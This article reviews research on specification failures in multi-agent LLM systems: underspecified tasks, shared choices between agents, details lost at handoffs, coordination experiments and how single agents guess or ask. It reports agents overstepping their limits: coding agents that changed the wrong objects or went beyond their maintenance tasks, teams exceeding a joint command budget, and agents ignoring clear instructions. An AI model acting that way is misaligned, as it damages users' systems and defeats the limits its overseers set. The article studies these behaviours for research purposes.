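# Specification failures in multi-agent LLM systems

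## What it means for a task shared by several agents to be underspecified

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to write text in reply to a prompt. It becomes an *agent* when the software around it gives it instructions, keeps a record of the work and lets it act, for example by calling tools or writing files. A *multi-agent system* combines the work of several agents to complete one task. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, use much the same definitions and list software engineering, drug discovery and scientific simulation among the uses researchers have explored.

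An agent's behavior depends on its *specification*, the goals, constraints, inputs and context from which it can tell what counts as doing the task correctly. Specifications are rarely complete, so an agent has to infer whatever they leave open. When several agents share a task, each makes its own inferences, and these may not match.

### How agents divide the work

In a chain, each agent finishes one stage and passes its output to the next agent. MetaGPT, an open-source system whose agents play the roles in a software company, works this way, and Cemri and colleagues class it as an assembly line. In other systems, one agent, the *orchestrator*, splits the task, writes instructions for the *subagents* and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a system, in which a lead agent plans the research and creates subagents that search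 at the same time and report back. Each subagent has its own context window, the text a model can take in at once, so it receives a fact from the orchestrator's window only if a message or file contains it.

Parallel workers can also be more independent than that. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of moving a large codebase from one software framework to another. Each worker takes one service from a shared queue and works on it for a long time, and a coordinator tests the combined result at the end. The workers cannot easily share what they find, so two of them may edit the same file or make incompatible changes without either receiving any sign of the conflict. Real systems often mix these arrangements.

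A *handoff* is any message or file by which one agent passes work to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word only when a specialist agent takes over the conversation, and contrasts this with a manager agent that calls specialists as tools and remains responsible for the reply. The wider sense is more useful for studying missing detail, because details can be lost in both arrangements.

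Most of what researchers know about these systems comes from *traces*. A trace is the full record of one run's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a record that includes the inputs and outputs of each step and the work that one agent delegates to another. Researchers can use this record to check whether an instruction reached the agent that needed it, which they can seldom tell from the finished product.

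### When a specification leaves too much open

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, call a request underspecified when it and the available context do not together determine a single intended sequence of actions. In their example, a user asks an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask what to do. Paying fits one reading of the request, but nothing in the context justifies choosing that reading over the others.

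Underspecification is different from ambiguity, which is a property of language. "Send the report to the team" has several possible meanings on its own, but only one for an agent that received an earlier message naming the team. The same sentence can therefore be underspecified for one agent and clear to another. This happens all the time in multi-agent systems because the agents do not have the same context.

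The standard of "one sequence of actions" is too strict if taken literally, because two programmers can name their variables differently and both do the job. A gap matters when the readings it leaves open lead to different results, which is hard to tell from the wording alone. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) test for this by removing a piece of information from a complete task, letting agents attempt the task several times and comparing the end states. They call the gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the end states vary, and benign if all runs reach the same successful end state, which means that the agents inferred the missing piece. Sometimes the removal leaves a different task that is complete in itself. For example, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a request for all users when the age limits are removed.

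Pu and colleagues made 233 reduced versions of tasks in a simulated software company by removing details. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become new tasks. These proportions do not apply to everyday requests, because the method favours removing details that a model has rated as critical and hard to guess. They do show that omitting a detail does not always cause a failure, even when the detail was chosen because it seemed likely to matter.

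Pu and colleagues also sort missing information into four kinds, based on how agents failed on 33 such tasks. When the *goal* is missing, the agent has no clear deliverable or test of completion. "Write the summary", for example, omits which summary, for whom and how long. When *constraints* are missing, the deliverable is clear but the rules or thresholds for producing it are not. "List top customers" does not specify whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders. When *input* is missing, the agent lacks the data, file or system it needs, or cannot tell which to use, as when it is told "Use the latest dataset" and can see several. Missing *context* includes background knowledge and unstated references, such as which tests are meant in "Deploy after tests".

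The boundaries between these kinds vary between studies. In *AM-Bench*, a set of 48 tasks with deliberately weakened instructions, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat inputs as part of context and so have three kinds. They also use "constraint" mainly for permissions and access rules, whereas Pu and colleagues include budgets, filters and methods, so the two studies' figures for "constraint gaps" are not comparable. Huang and colleagues also make a useful distinction within each kind between ambiguous and missing information. The full version of one task asks for an exact count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with the goal missing identifies the file but doesn't say what to produce.

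### Open choices and shared choices

A programming example in *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) shows what changes when two agents work from one incomplete specification. In Python, a class bundles data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. Two agents each write some of the methods for a class that stores job advertisements. They do not communicate while they work, and a program then joins their code.

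If the instruction is "add to the job_listings list", both agents use a list, and their parts fit together. If the instruction is only "publish positions", one agent may store the advertisements in a list, where each item has a numbered place, while the other may use a dictionary, where a program finds each item by a key such as an identification code. Both are ordinary ways to store job advertisements, so a reviewer who read only one agent's half would have no reason to object.

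The joined class, however, has only one `job_listings`, so one agent's method fails whichever structure is used. If `job_listings` is a list, the second agent's method raises an error when it looks up an advertisement under the key "A17", because a list accepts only whole-number positions. If it is a dictionary, the first agent's method fails when it tries to append an item, because dictionaries have no append operation.

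An *open choice* is a detail that the specification does not settle. Most open choices are harmless, such as the name of a temporary variable inside one method, which no other code depends on. A *shared choice* is an open choice on which the work of two or more agents must agree, such as whether to use a list or a dictionary. A single agent writing the whole class can see its first method when it writes the second and make the same choice. It can still fail if it picks a list and the user's other programs expect a dictionary. Two agents run the same risk, and their choices may also conflict with each other.

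Settling one shared choice may reveal another that is still open. As Chacón Sartori notes, two agents can both use dictionaries and still disagree on the names of the keys. A simple check of data structures would miss that disagreement.

Chacón Sartori instructed one agent in his tests to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries. The example therefore shows the damage when two agents have different preferences, but not how often their preferences would differ without such instructions. Two copies of one model with identical instructions might well make the same guess.

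Shared choices also arise outside code. In early versions of its research system, Anthropic let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the automotive chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Each search was a fair reading of the instruction, but nobody had settled which subagent would cover what. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Most of these would also be useful to a single agent, but boundaries between agents exist only once somebody divides the task.

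### Absent, lost and disobeyed

Suppose the joined class breaks because one subagent used a dictionary where the rest of the code needed a list. The same error message could have three causes. If nobody wrote down which structure to use, the detail was *absent*. If the user named the structure but the orchestrator left it out of its message to that subagent, the detail was *lost* at a handoff. If the subagent received the instruction and used a dictionary anyway, it *disobeyed*.

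Information gets lost in both directions between an orchestrator and its subagents. Cemri and colleagues show a run in which an agent operating a phone service knew the required username format but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor did not ask and repeatedly tried to log in, and the task failed. In long chains of command, the usual cause is compression. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear or get lost in summaries after several handoffs. Such losses can be hard to notice. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in messages between agents, reports that 20.7% of 8,335 failures with complete detection records remained silent.

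*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) breaks communication down further into three requirements: the message format must preserve the information that the joint decision needs, the sender must select and transmit the relevant evidence, and the recipient must use it correctly. A failure in the format or the sender's selection is loss, while a failure by the recipient is closer to disobedience. However, the recipient may instead have misread an instruction it was trying to follow, and a trace does not always show which happened.

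A case from Cemri and colleagues shows how hard it can be to identify a specification failure from the end product alone. They asked ChatDev, another system modelled on a software company, for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a daily five-letter word. The program drew its words from a fixed list, which looks like the result of a missing detail, since the request had not ruled out such a list. They then explicitly asked for a game without a fixed word bank, and ChatDev again produced a fixed list, along with new errors. The second request included the missing detail, but requests to ChatDev pass through phases of design, coding and testing, in which agents converse in pairs. The ban may have been lost along the way, or the programming agent may have ignored it. Cemri and colleagues blame the way the system interprets specifications, which is compatible with either explanation.

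Scoring methods can also blur the line between underspecification and disobedience. Huang and colleagues judge every run against the complete specification, including rules they removed from the agent's instructions. In one version of a scheduling task, the request no longer prohibits access to certain material, and an agent that opens it still fails the compliance check. This is a sensible way to measure the damage from a missing rule, but a reader who saw only the compliance score could easily mistake the result for disobedience.

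A count of "specification failures" can mislead if it combines these faults, because each needs a different remedy. A detail that was never given calls for a fuller brief, one lost between agents calls for a better handoff, and an agent that disobeys clear instructions may need closer checking or a better underlying model. Suppose that, of 100 failed runs, 10 are due to details never given, 20 to lost details and 30 to disobedience. An analyst who files all three under "specification" would report a share of 60%, but longer briefs would directly address only 10 of the 100 runs. A similar grouping appears in the classification by Cemri and colleagues, which puts unclear task specifications and violations of clear constraints in the same category.

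A count of failures also depends on its unit, because analysts usually look in each trace for *failure modes*, which are named types of fault, and one trace can show several. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 456 traces with some failure of communication or deliberation, and 484 labels on them. In 98 of these traces, the agents interpreted the task, its terms or the answer it called for differently. In 29, one part of the system held relevant information that it did not communicate clearly. A count of specification failures should separate these two categories, as this study does. But the agents' interpretations could differ because the wording was ambiguous or because one agent misread clear wording.

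Two questions remain to be tested. The first is whether missing detail harms performance more when several agents share a task than when one agent does it all. Testing this requires a *single-agent baseline*, the result when one agent does the whole task. A single agent also does worse with less detailed instructions, so only the difference between the two declines can be attributed to sharing the work. The second question is what share of failures comes from specification, once absent, lost and disobeyed instructions are counted separately.

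## Theoretical reasons why missing detail may cost more when work is divided

When a task is divided between agents, their reasonable guesses about a missing detail can conflict, a failure that a single agent mostly avoids. The simple probability model below shows how quickly that risk could grow. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of how often real agents disagree.

### A simple model of agreement

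Suppose a specification leaves open whether to store records in a list or a dictionary, and each agent picks a list with probability 0.8 and a dictionary with probability 0.2. Two agents that choose independently both pick lists 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both pick dictionaries 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree 68% of the time. If pᵢ is the probability of option i, then n agents choosing independently agree with probability Σ pᵢⁿ, summed over all options. If a task contains k shared choices like this one, each independent of the others, the agents agree on all of them with probability (Σ pᵢⁿ)ᵏ. For two agents and three choices, that is about 31%. Four agents agree about 41% of the time on one choice and about 7% of the time on all three.

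A single agent that remembers its first choice avoids this problem if either structure would work. If the user needs a list, however, the missing detail can also make a single agent fail, since it picks a list only 80% of the time. Two agents must both pick a list, which happens 64% of the time.

| Agents | Any option works if all agree: one choice | Any option works if all agree: three choices | Only the likelier option works: one choice | Only the likelier option works: three choices |
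|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 51% |
| 2 | 68% | 31% | 64% | 26% |
| 4 | 41% | 7% | 41% | 7% |

On a single choice, performance drops by 32 percentage points from one agent to two when any matching pair would do, but by only 16 when the user wants a list. Most of this difference comes from the single-agent baseline, since the two-agent results are similar. Dividing the work can therefore do the most harm when the missing detail seems too trivial to write down because either option would be fine.

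A strong default reduces the harm. If each agent picks a list 95% of the time, two agents agree on one choice about 90% of the time and on all of three such choices 74% of the time.

The gap between one agent and two does not necessarily keep growing as the specification loses detail. When the user wants a list every time, the gap is 16 points with one open choice and 25 with three, but only 19 with six, because the single agent usually fails then too. An experiment could therefore find a constant gap even as the number of conflicts grows.

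Disagreement between agents can be useful. In the example where the user wants a list, a lone agent picks a dictionary 20% of the time and gets no warning. Two agents both make that mistake only 4% of the time, and in another 32% of cases their parts conflict. If every conflict is noticed and the user is asked, the pair gets the right answer 96% of the time, against 80% for the lone agent. This requires a check that compares the parts and a user who is available to answer.

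### Do agents guess independently?

The 68% figure depends on an agent's choice varying between attempts at the same task. A count of 80% lists and 20% dictionaries could come from a model that always uses lists for some tasks and dictionaries for others. Two copies of that model with the same instructions would agree every time. If the agents have different preferences, 68% is too high. When one picks lists 80% of the time and the other picks dictionaries 80% of the time, they agree only 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).

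People can often agree without communicating because one option stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*. Two people who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100 would rarely succeed by choosing at random, but many people choose 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They used a sample to estimate the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability that a player gives answer i.

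Models from the same family agreed more often than a mixed group did. But the models' choices did not always match people's. When asked to match a partner's choice among five times of the week, people mostly picked Saturday night, while the models tended to split between two answers. When told that they and their partner were from Nottingham, the models nearly always picked Saturday night too, and two randomly chosen answers matched about 95% of the time.

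Some habits lead agents to agree only when they see the same input. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option in the list, although the order was random. Two agents with this habit will choose the same option if their lists are in the same order, but agents with different contexts may see different orders.

Even copies of one model seem to coordinate less reliably in larger groups. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by having copies of each play games together. Each player chose once, could not communicate, and knew that the others were running the same model. Scores were set so that 1 meant the best joint result and 0 meant the result of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five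 of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four.

The researchers also tested 11 smaller open-weight models in games between two teams, with four to six agents in total. When each agent had two options, eight of the 11 scored below zero on coordination. Those games rewarded teams for splitting their choices in similar proportions, which is not quite the same as getting every agent to use one data structure. The researchers left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 because of the cost, so it is unclear how stronger models would perform in larger groups.

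Shared habits become a disadvantage when agents need to choose differently. In two-player games that rewarded different choices, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, which Sinishaw and colleagues attribute to copies making the same choice. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports a similar failure in a cooking game, where identical agents went to the same station and none prepared the input it needed. The duplicated searches in Anthropic's research system may have had a similar cause. If two agents independently choose subtask A with probability 0.8 and subtask B otherwise, they cover both only 32% of the time.

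Different models may also have opposite ideas of the obvious choice. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob can guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between her and Bob and let him see the animal. Removing the wall is the best strategy because they have never agreed what the light means. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 guessed "dog" because it considered that meaning the "natural convention".

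Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy made their coordination worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases without this information, but in only about 5% with it. It generally turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. This result is compatible with the high scores in the two-player games of Sinishaw and colleagues, because their players chose from a payoff table that both could see, whereas Alice had to invent a code that Bob could decode. Sinishaw and colleagues also told every player about the copies, so their results do not show whether that information helped.

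### Choices that cross a boundary

Whether a choice is shared depends partly on how the work is divided. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas compared two designs for a program that builds an index. In the first, each module carried out one processing step, and all the modules relied on the text's storage format. In the second, one module handled storage, and the others reached the text only through its functions. A change to the storage format affected every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas recommended that each module hide a design decision that is difficult or likely to change.

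If one agent writes all the code that stores job advertisements, it can use a list or a dictionary without telling the other agents. They only need to know the code's *interface*: which functions to call, what to pass to them and what they return. If the specification leaves any of these details open, the agents on both sides have to guess.

Chacón Sartori cites Parnas on the need for precise interfaces, but his own experiment divides the work in a way that makes coordination hard. He assigns the methods of a class alternately to two agents, which separates methods that depend on one another. This is useful for provoking conflicts, but the penalty he measures may be larger than it would be for a team that divides its work into parts with fewer dependencies between them.

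Better boundaries reduce the number of shared choices, but no specification can settle them all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) makes this case by comparing the objectives people give an AI system to a contract. People who draft contracts cannot foresee every situation, and writing terms for all the situations they can foresee would cost too much. Contracts work anyway because laws and shared norms supply the missing terms. An employee told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way without being told to, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over.

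Dividing a task increases the number of details that someone has to specify. A user who wants a job board has no reason to mention dictionary keys, and two agents relying on general background knowledge may not choose the same ones.

### What a message can carry

A detail that the user provided can still be lost before it reaches the agent that needs it. The *data processing inequality*, a result from information theory, limits how well later agents can make up for this loss. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message that an agent writes from C. The *mutual information* I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. If M depends on Y only through C, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). The message can therefore contain at most as much information about the correct answer as the context does, and the same limit applies at every later handoff.

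*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) shows that the best possible agent with the full context is at least as accurate as the best possible agent with only a message written from that context. The agent with the full context could write the message itself, ignore everything else and then do whatever the recipient would have done. The two can be equally accurate if the message keeps everything relevant.

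Suppose a user asks for dates with the month first, and the orchestrator tells a subagent only to "format the dates". The subagent doesn't know which order the user wants. It can follow the usual practice, which will often be right, but users are probably more likely to mention a preference when it is unusual, and then the usual practice is wrong. A detail is also more likely to be lost when it passes through more handoffs. If each handoff independently preserves a detail 90% of the time, the detail survives five handoffs only 59% of the time.

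A subagent is in a better position if it has a source of information besides the message. It may be able to read the original request, look at existing files with dates in them or ask the user. The inequality still holds for the message, but it doesn't limit the subagent to what the message contains.

Several agents may still beat one in practice, despite the inequality. Tran and Kiela assume that the single agent makes full use of its context, but real models often miss details in long or noisy inputs. A team may then get more from short, clear messages than one agent gets from a long context. *PACE* (2026) notes that the argument also requires a fixed total budget for reasoning, and that teams can get around the limit when a task needs separate contexts or parallel tools.

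Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require a model to combine several facts. They gave single agents and teams the same budget of reasoning tokens, the small units of text that models produce. With 500 tokens, average accuracy was 39.0% for a single agent and 37.6% for a chain of agents. With 100 tokens, the chain scored 36.4% and the single agent 29.0%, but that budget was too small for either to reason usefully. The experiments did not deliberately remove details from the questions, so they are mainly evidence about how much accuracy is lost when agents pass reasoning to each other. They provide little evidence about what happens when a message omits an instruction.

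### When every agent is right and the result is wrong

In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gives an exact condition for when an agent or a team has enough information. He calls each possible state of affairs a world, and several worlds may look the same to the agent. The agent can guarantee a valid action if and only if, for every observation it might make, at least one action is valid in every world consistent with that observation.

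In the earlier request to "handle" a payment, the user may want the agent to pay it or reject it. Neither action is valid in both worlds, but asking the user is a safe choice if it is acceptable in both. The condition therefore requires the agent to know only enough to find an action that is valid in every world it cannot rule out.

If k worlds look the same to an agent and no action is valid in more than one of them, random guessing cannot guarantee a success rate above 1/k. The agent behaves the same way in all k worlds, so its chances of success across them add up to at most 1. This limit is for the worst case, so it is consistent with the 80% success rate in the agreement model. An agent that picks lists 80% of the time succeeds 80% of the time if the user wants a list, but only 20% of the time if the user wants a dictionary.

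Discussion among agents cannot supply detail missing from their combined knowledge unless somebody brings in new information, because every message depends on what the agents already knew. If they must make a shared choice and any option works, they may only need to talk and settle on one. But if the user wants a particular option and none of the agents knows which, talking may lead them to agree on the wrong one.

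Parts can also fail to fit together even when no information is missing. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each control one setting. A's setting must match B's, B's must match C's, and A's must differ from C's. Any two of these rules can hold together, but all three cannot. For a system to be coherent, Heng therefore requires that worlds allowing different actions look different in at least one agent's view, and that every set of views that match where they overlap come from a possible world.

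Checking agents in pairs is enough to catch contradictions if the overlaps between agents form a tree, a result that Heng credits to earlier database research by Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis. The overlaps form a tree in a chain of planner, coder and tester, and also when an orchestrator holds all the shared information and checks it with each subagent separately. If three teams each share an interface with the other two, the overlaps form a loop. Pairwise checks can then miss a contradiction if the teams compare only the options they would accept, but will catch it if they compare the values they have chosen.

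Conversions between formats can fail similarly. In one of Heng's examples, a design agent converts a beam's length from 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres. A fabrication agent converts this to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and a cost agent converts the result back to metres, getting 1.016 metres. Each conversion looks plausible alone, and the error becomes obvious only when somebody compares the final length with the original.

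Heng reports ten studies, including agent experiments, computer checks of the mathematics and analyses of existing data. In one experiment, the model gpt-6-sol read a log of changes to a shared setting and had to name the current version. It solved all 40 tasks when the log included the last event. When Heng hid that event, three answers fitted the log equally well, and the model got 12 to 17 of the 40 right across levels of reasoning effort. Adding a reviewer or taking a majority vote did no better. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

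That outcome follows from the design of the tasks, so it confirms the logic but does not show how often such facts are hidden in real tasks. The guesses in a follow-up with 80 new tasks are more informative. In 76 of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly named the version from before the hidden event. Copies of a model with this habit would nearly always give the same wrong answer on such tasks.

Agents that share a limit may exceed it even when they can see how much of it they have used. In another experiment, Heng gave teams a joint budget of 20 command runs. All five ordinary teams exceeded it, and four of five did so even with a live count. No team exceeded it when the software refused further runs or when each role had its own fixed quota. These are small samples from one task, but they suggest that a specification can state a constraint clearly without saying who must enforce it.

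Heng's test of split views comes closest to measuring the effect of dividing the work. The agents had to match equivalent terms across several vocabularies. One agent that saw all the candidate matches left no hidden contradictions in 40 tasks. When separate agents each saw only one pair of vocabularies, contradictions remained in 9 of the 40 combined results, and a pairwise check caught none of them. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.803 with the full view and 0.796 with split views, where 1 is perfect. A check of the whole network removed all nine contradictions but also deleted 47 matches and lowered accuracy to 0.774.

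## What a single agent does with missing information

The damage from a gap in shared instructions depends partly on how a single agent handles it. In the agreement model above, each agent had an invented 80% chance of picking the likelier option. Single-agent experiments provide measured rates, although most use deliberately incomplete tasks.

### How often models guess correctly

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts don't state. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers checked the outputs against all 20. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if a model met it more than 98% of the time.

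By that standard, the models guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements. They did best on format (70.7%), for example by opening with a summary, and worst on conditional requirements (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather, which matters only for some trips. They guessed 65.2% of the requirements that came from developers' existing prompts, so some of what developers write down may be unnecessary. A model that falls short of the 98% threshold may still meet the requirement most of the time. On average, leaving a requirement out made models 22.6% less likely to meet it.

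Models guessed at unstated requirements less consistently than they followed stated ones. Across prompts, the rate at which a model met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When Yang and colleagues controlled for conflicts between requirements, the figures were 7.9% for unstated requirements and 0.8% for stated ones. The prompts differed in which other requirements they stated, so a model's guess about one detail can depend on instructions about something else. In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator usually gives each subagent a different brief, so two copies of one model may guess differently about a detail that neither brief mentions.

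A model's guesses also change when developers update it. For 5.9% of unstated requirements, compliance fell by more than 20% after an update, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim.

These results come from GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3 models, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Of the three models in the main comparison, o3-mini guessed the most at 44.7%, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. Current models probably guess even more, but their guesses would not necessarily be more stable.

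Tests by Huang and colleagues on models from 2026 suggest that agents are still inconsistent when information is missing. When the goal was ambiguous, agents succeeded in at least one of three identical attempts in 39.7% of cases, but in all three in only 10.8%. With complete instructions, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%. Attempts can fail for reasons other than a bad guess, but the wider gap under ambiguous goals suggests that agents often interpret the same incomplete request differently each time.

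### Success when an important detail is missing

Pu and colleagues looked for details that decide whether a long task succeeds. They had a language model split the instructions into short segments, such as a file name or a threshold, and score each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 on two measures. *Criticality* is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. *Guessability* is 1 if the value is obvious, 0.5 if the agent could discover it and 0 if somebody has to tell the agent.

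The method ranks segments by criticality × (1 − guessability). A required name for an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the task fails under any other name and the agent cannot guess it. An essential input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. These scores are only a model's predictions, which is why the agent trials described earlier are needed.

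Researchers tested GPT-5.2, two Gemini 3 models (Flash and Pro) and two Claude 4.5 models (Sonnet and Opus) on three sets of tasks, but did not test Opus on the code repairs. The table gives the average share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts. The last column shows the results when agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the removed detail.

| Tasks | Complete instructions | Detail removed | Detail removed, agent can ask |
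|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The drops in the middle column are weak evidence of how agents handle ordinary requests, because the researchers chose how many harmful omissions to include. Half of the reduced tool-use tasks and 31% of the code repairs were outcome-critical, meaning that agents had failed every trial without the missing detail. The effect of asking is more informative, since it recovered over half of the loss in tool use but only about a fifth in office work, where agents often failed even with complete instructions.

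The average for code repair combines very different results from individual models. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. The other three models asked in 12% of attempts or fewer, and their success rates changed by between −1 and 4 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, yet its average score for partial progress was 7 points higher when it had the option to ask, so small gains in this experiment may be noise.

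Huang and colleagues compared how agents perform when different kinds of information are unclear. They tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four *harnesses*, the programs that manage a model's context and tool use. Each of the 48 tasks had a full version and six weakened versions, and all 20 combinations of model and harness attempted each version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. *Completion* means that the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. *Compliance* means that it broke none of the full task's rules, and *success* requires both.

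| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Average tokens | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 | 15.6% |
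| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 | 4.9% |

The study's main figures average the results for ambiguous and missing information. By this measure, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 points, unclear context added about 66,600 tokens per run, and unclear constraints lowered compliance by 73.0 points. Considered separately, missing goals lowered completion by 63.2 points, and missing context added about 59,100 tokens per run. Ambiguous context added more tokens, possibly because agents spent more effort comparing sources. Despite the extra tokens, success fell by about 50 points or more in both context conditions.

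Runs with missing goals had a low completion rate partly because nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask counted as incomplete. Asking was a sensible response when the line-counting request named only the file. With GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 missing-goal runs broke no rules but left the task unfinished. The agent had asked for clarification in 55 of those 112.

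Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the same system's average result on the full task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints. The estimate assumes that a reply would restore all the missing information, and it ignores any rule the agent had already broken.

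The figures for missing constraints are even harder to interpret. In the scheduling task mentioned earlier, the missing-constraint version drops the ban on private material and also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the private material is following the instructions it has, so the 4.7% compliance rate cannot be used to estimate how often agents would break an unstated rule without such encouragement. The ambiguous version, where compliance was 46.6%, is a fairer test because it still prohibits clearly secret material, although its tool descriptions present the restricted tools as part of the submission process.

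An agent that guesses can also do damage outside the task. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. Each task had 32 versions of its instructions, from fully explicit to vague about both the action and its target. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed the wrong object or went further than the task required. Agents changed the wrong object mainly because the target was unclear. They did not have to confirm each action, so these rates may not apply where a person approves every step.

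### Whether agents notice a gap and ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested coding agents on 500 reports of real software problems. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing details such as error messages and code, and also played a user who had the full version. Without explicit encouragement, the models almost never asked a question. When the instructions required them to ask, every model solved more problems, up to 74% more than with the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate reached 89% of what it was with the full report. But the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, so some of the gain may come from information that the full report did not contain.

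In a second test, agents received either a full or a shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. An agent that never asked would make the right choice half the time. When the instructions only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 74% of the time. It asked questions about 8% of the full reports and failed to ask about 44% of the shortened ones. Its accuracy rose to 89% when the instructions described questions as critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the wording. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about 95% of the full reports, which needed none.

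Newer models do not consistently ask more. GPT-5.2 used the question tool in at least 81% of attempts on each of the three task sets from Pu and colleagues, while Gemini 3 Flash used it in half of the tool-use attempts and none of the code repair attempts. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate computers for users with different personas. On its information-finding tasks, where users most often left requirements out, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked in more than 5% of cases. The ideal rate may be well below 100%, since an agent has no reason to ask when nothing is missing.

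Agents that do ask questions often ask the wrong ones. Of the 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted. Another 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

The harness can affect whether an agent asks for missing information as much as the model does. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents asked in 26.6% of runs across the six weakened conditions with the NullClaw harness, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Switching harnesses may therefore change how often an agent guesses, even if the model stays the same.

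### Why agents infer instead of asking

Agents may guess to avoid interrupting someone, and this explanation has the most direct experimental support. Pu and colleagues added different notes about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and counted its questions over 300 tool-use attempts. It asked 266 questions when the note described a user waiting to help, but only 124 when the note described a busy executive. The average gain in partial progress from asking was 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. However, the first note also included an instruction not to guess, and the second included an instruction to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment shows that instructions about interruption affect how often an agent asks, but not that agents try to avoid interrupting users when nobody mentions it.

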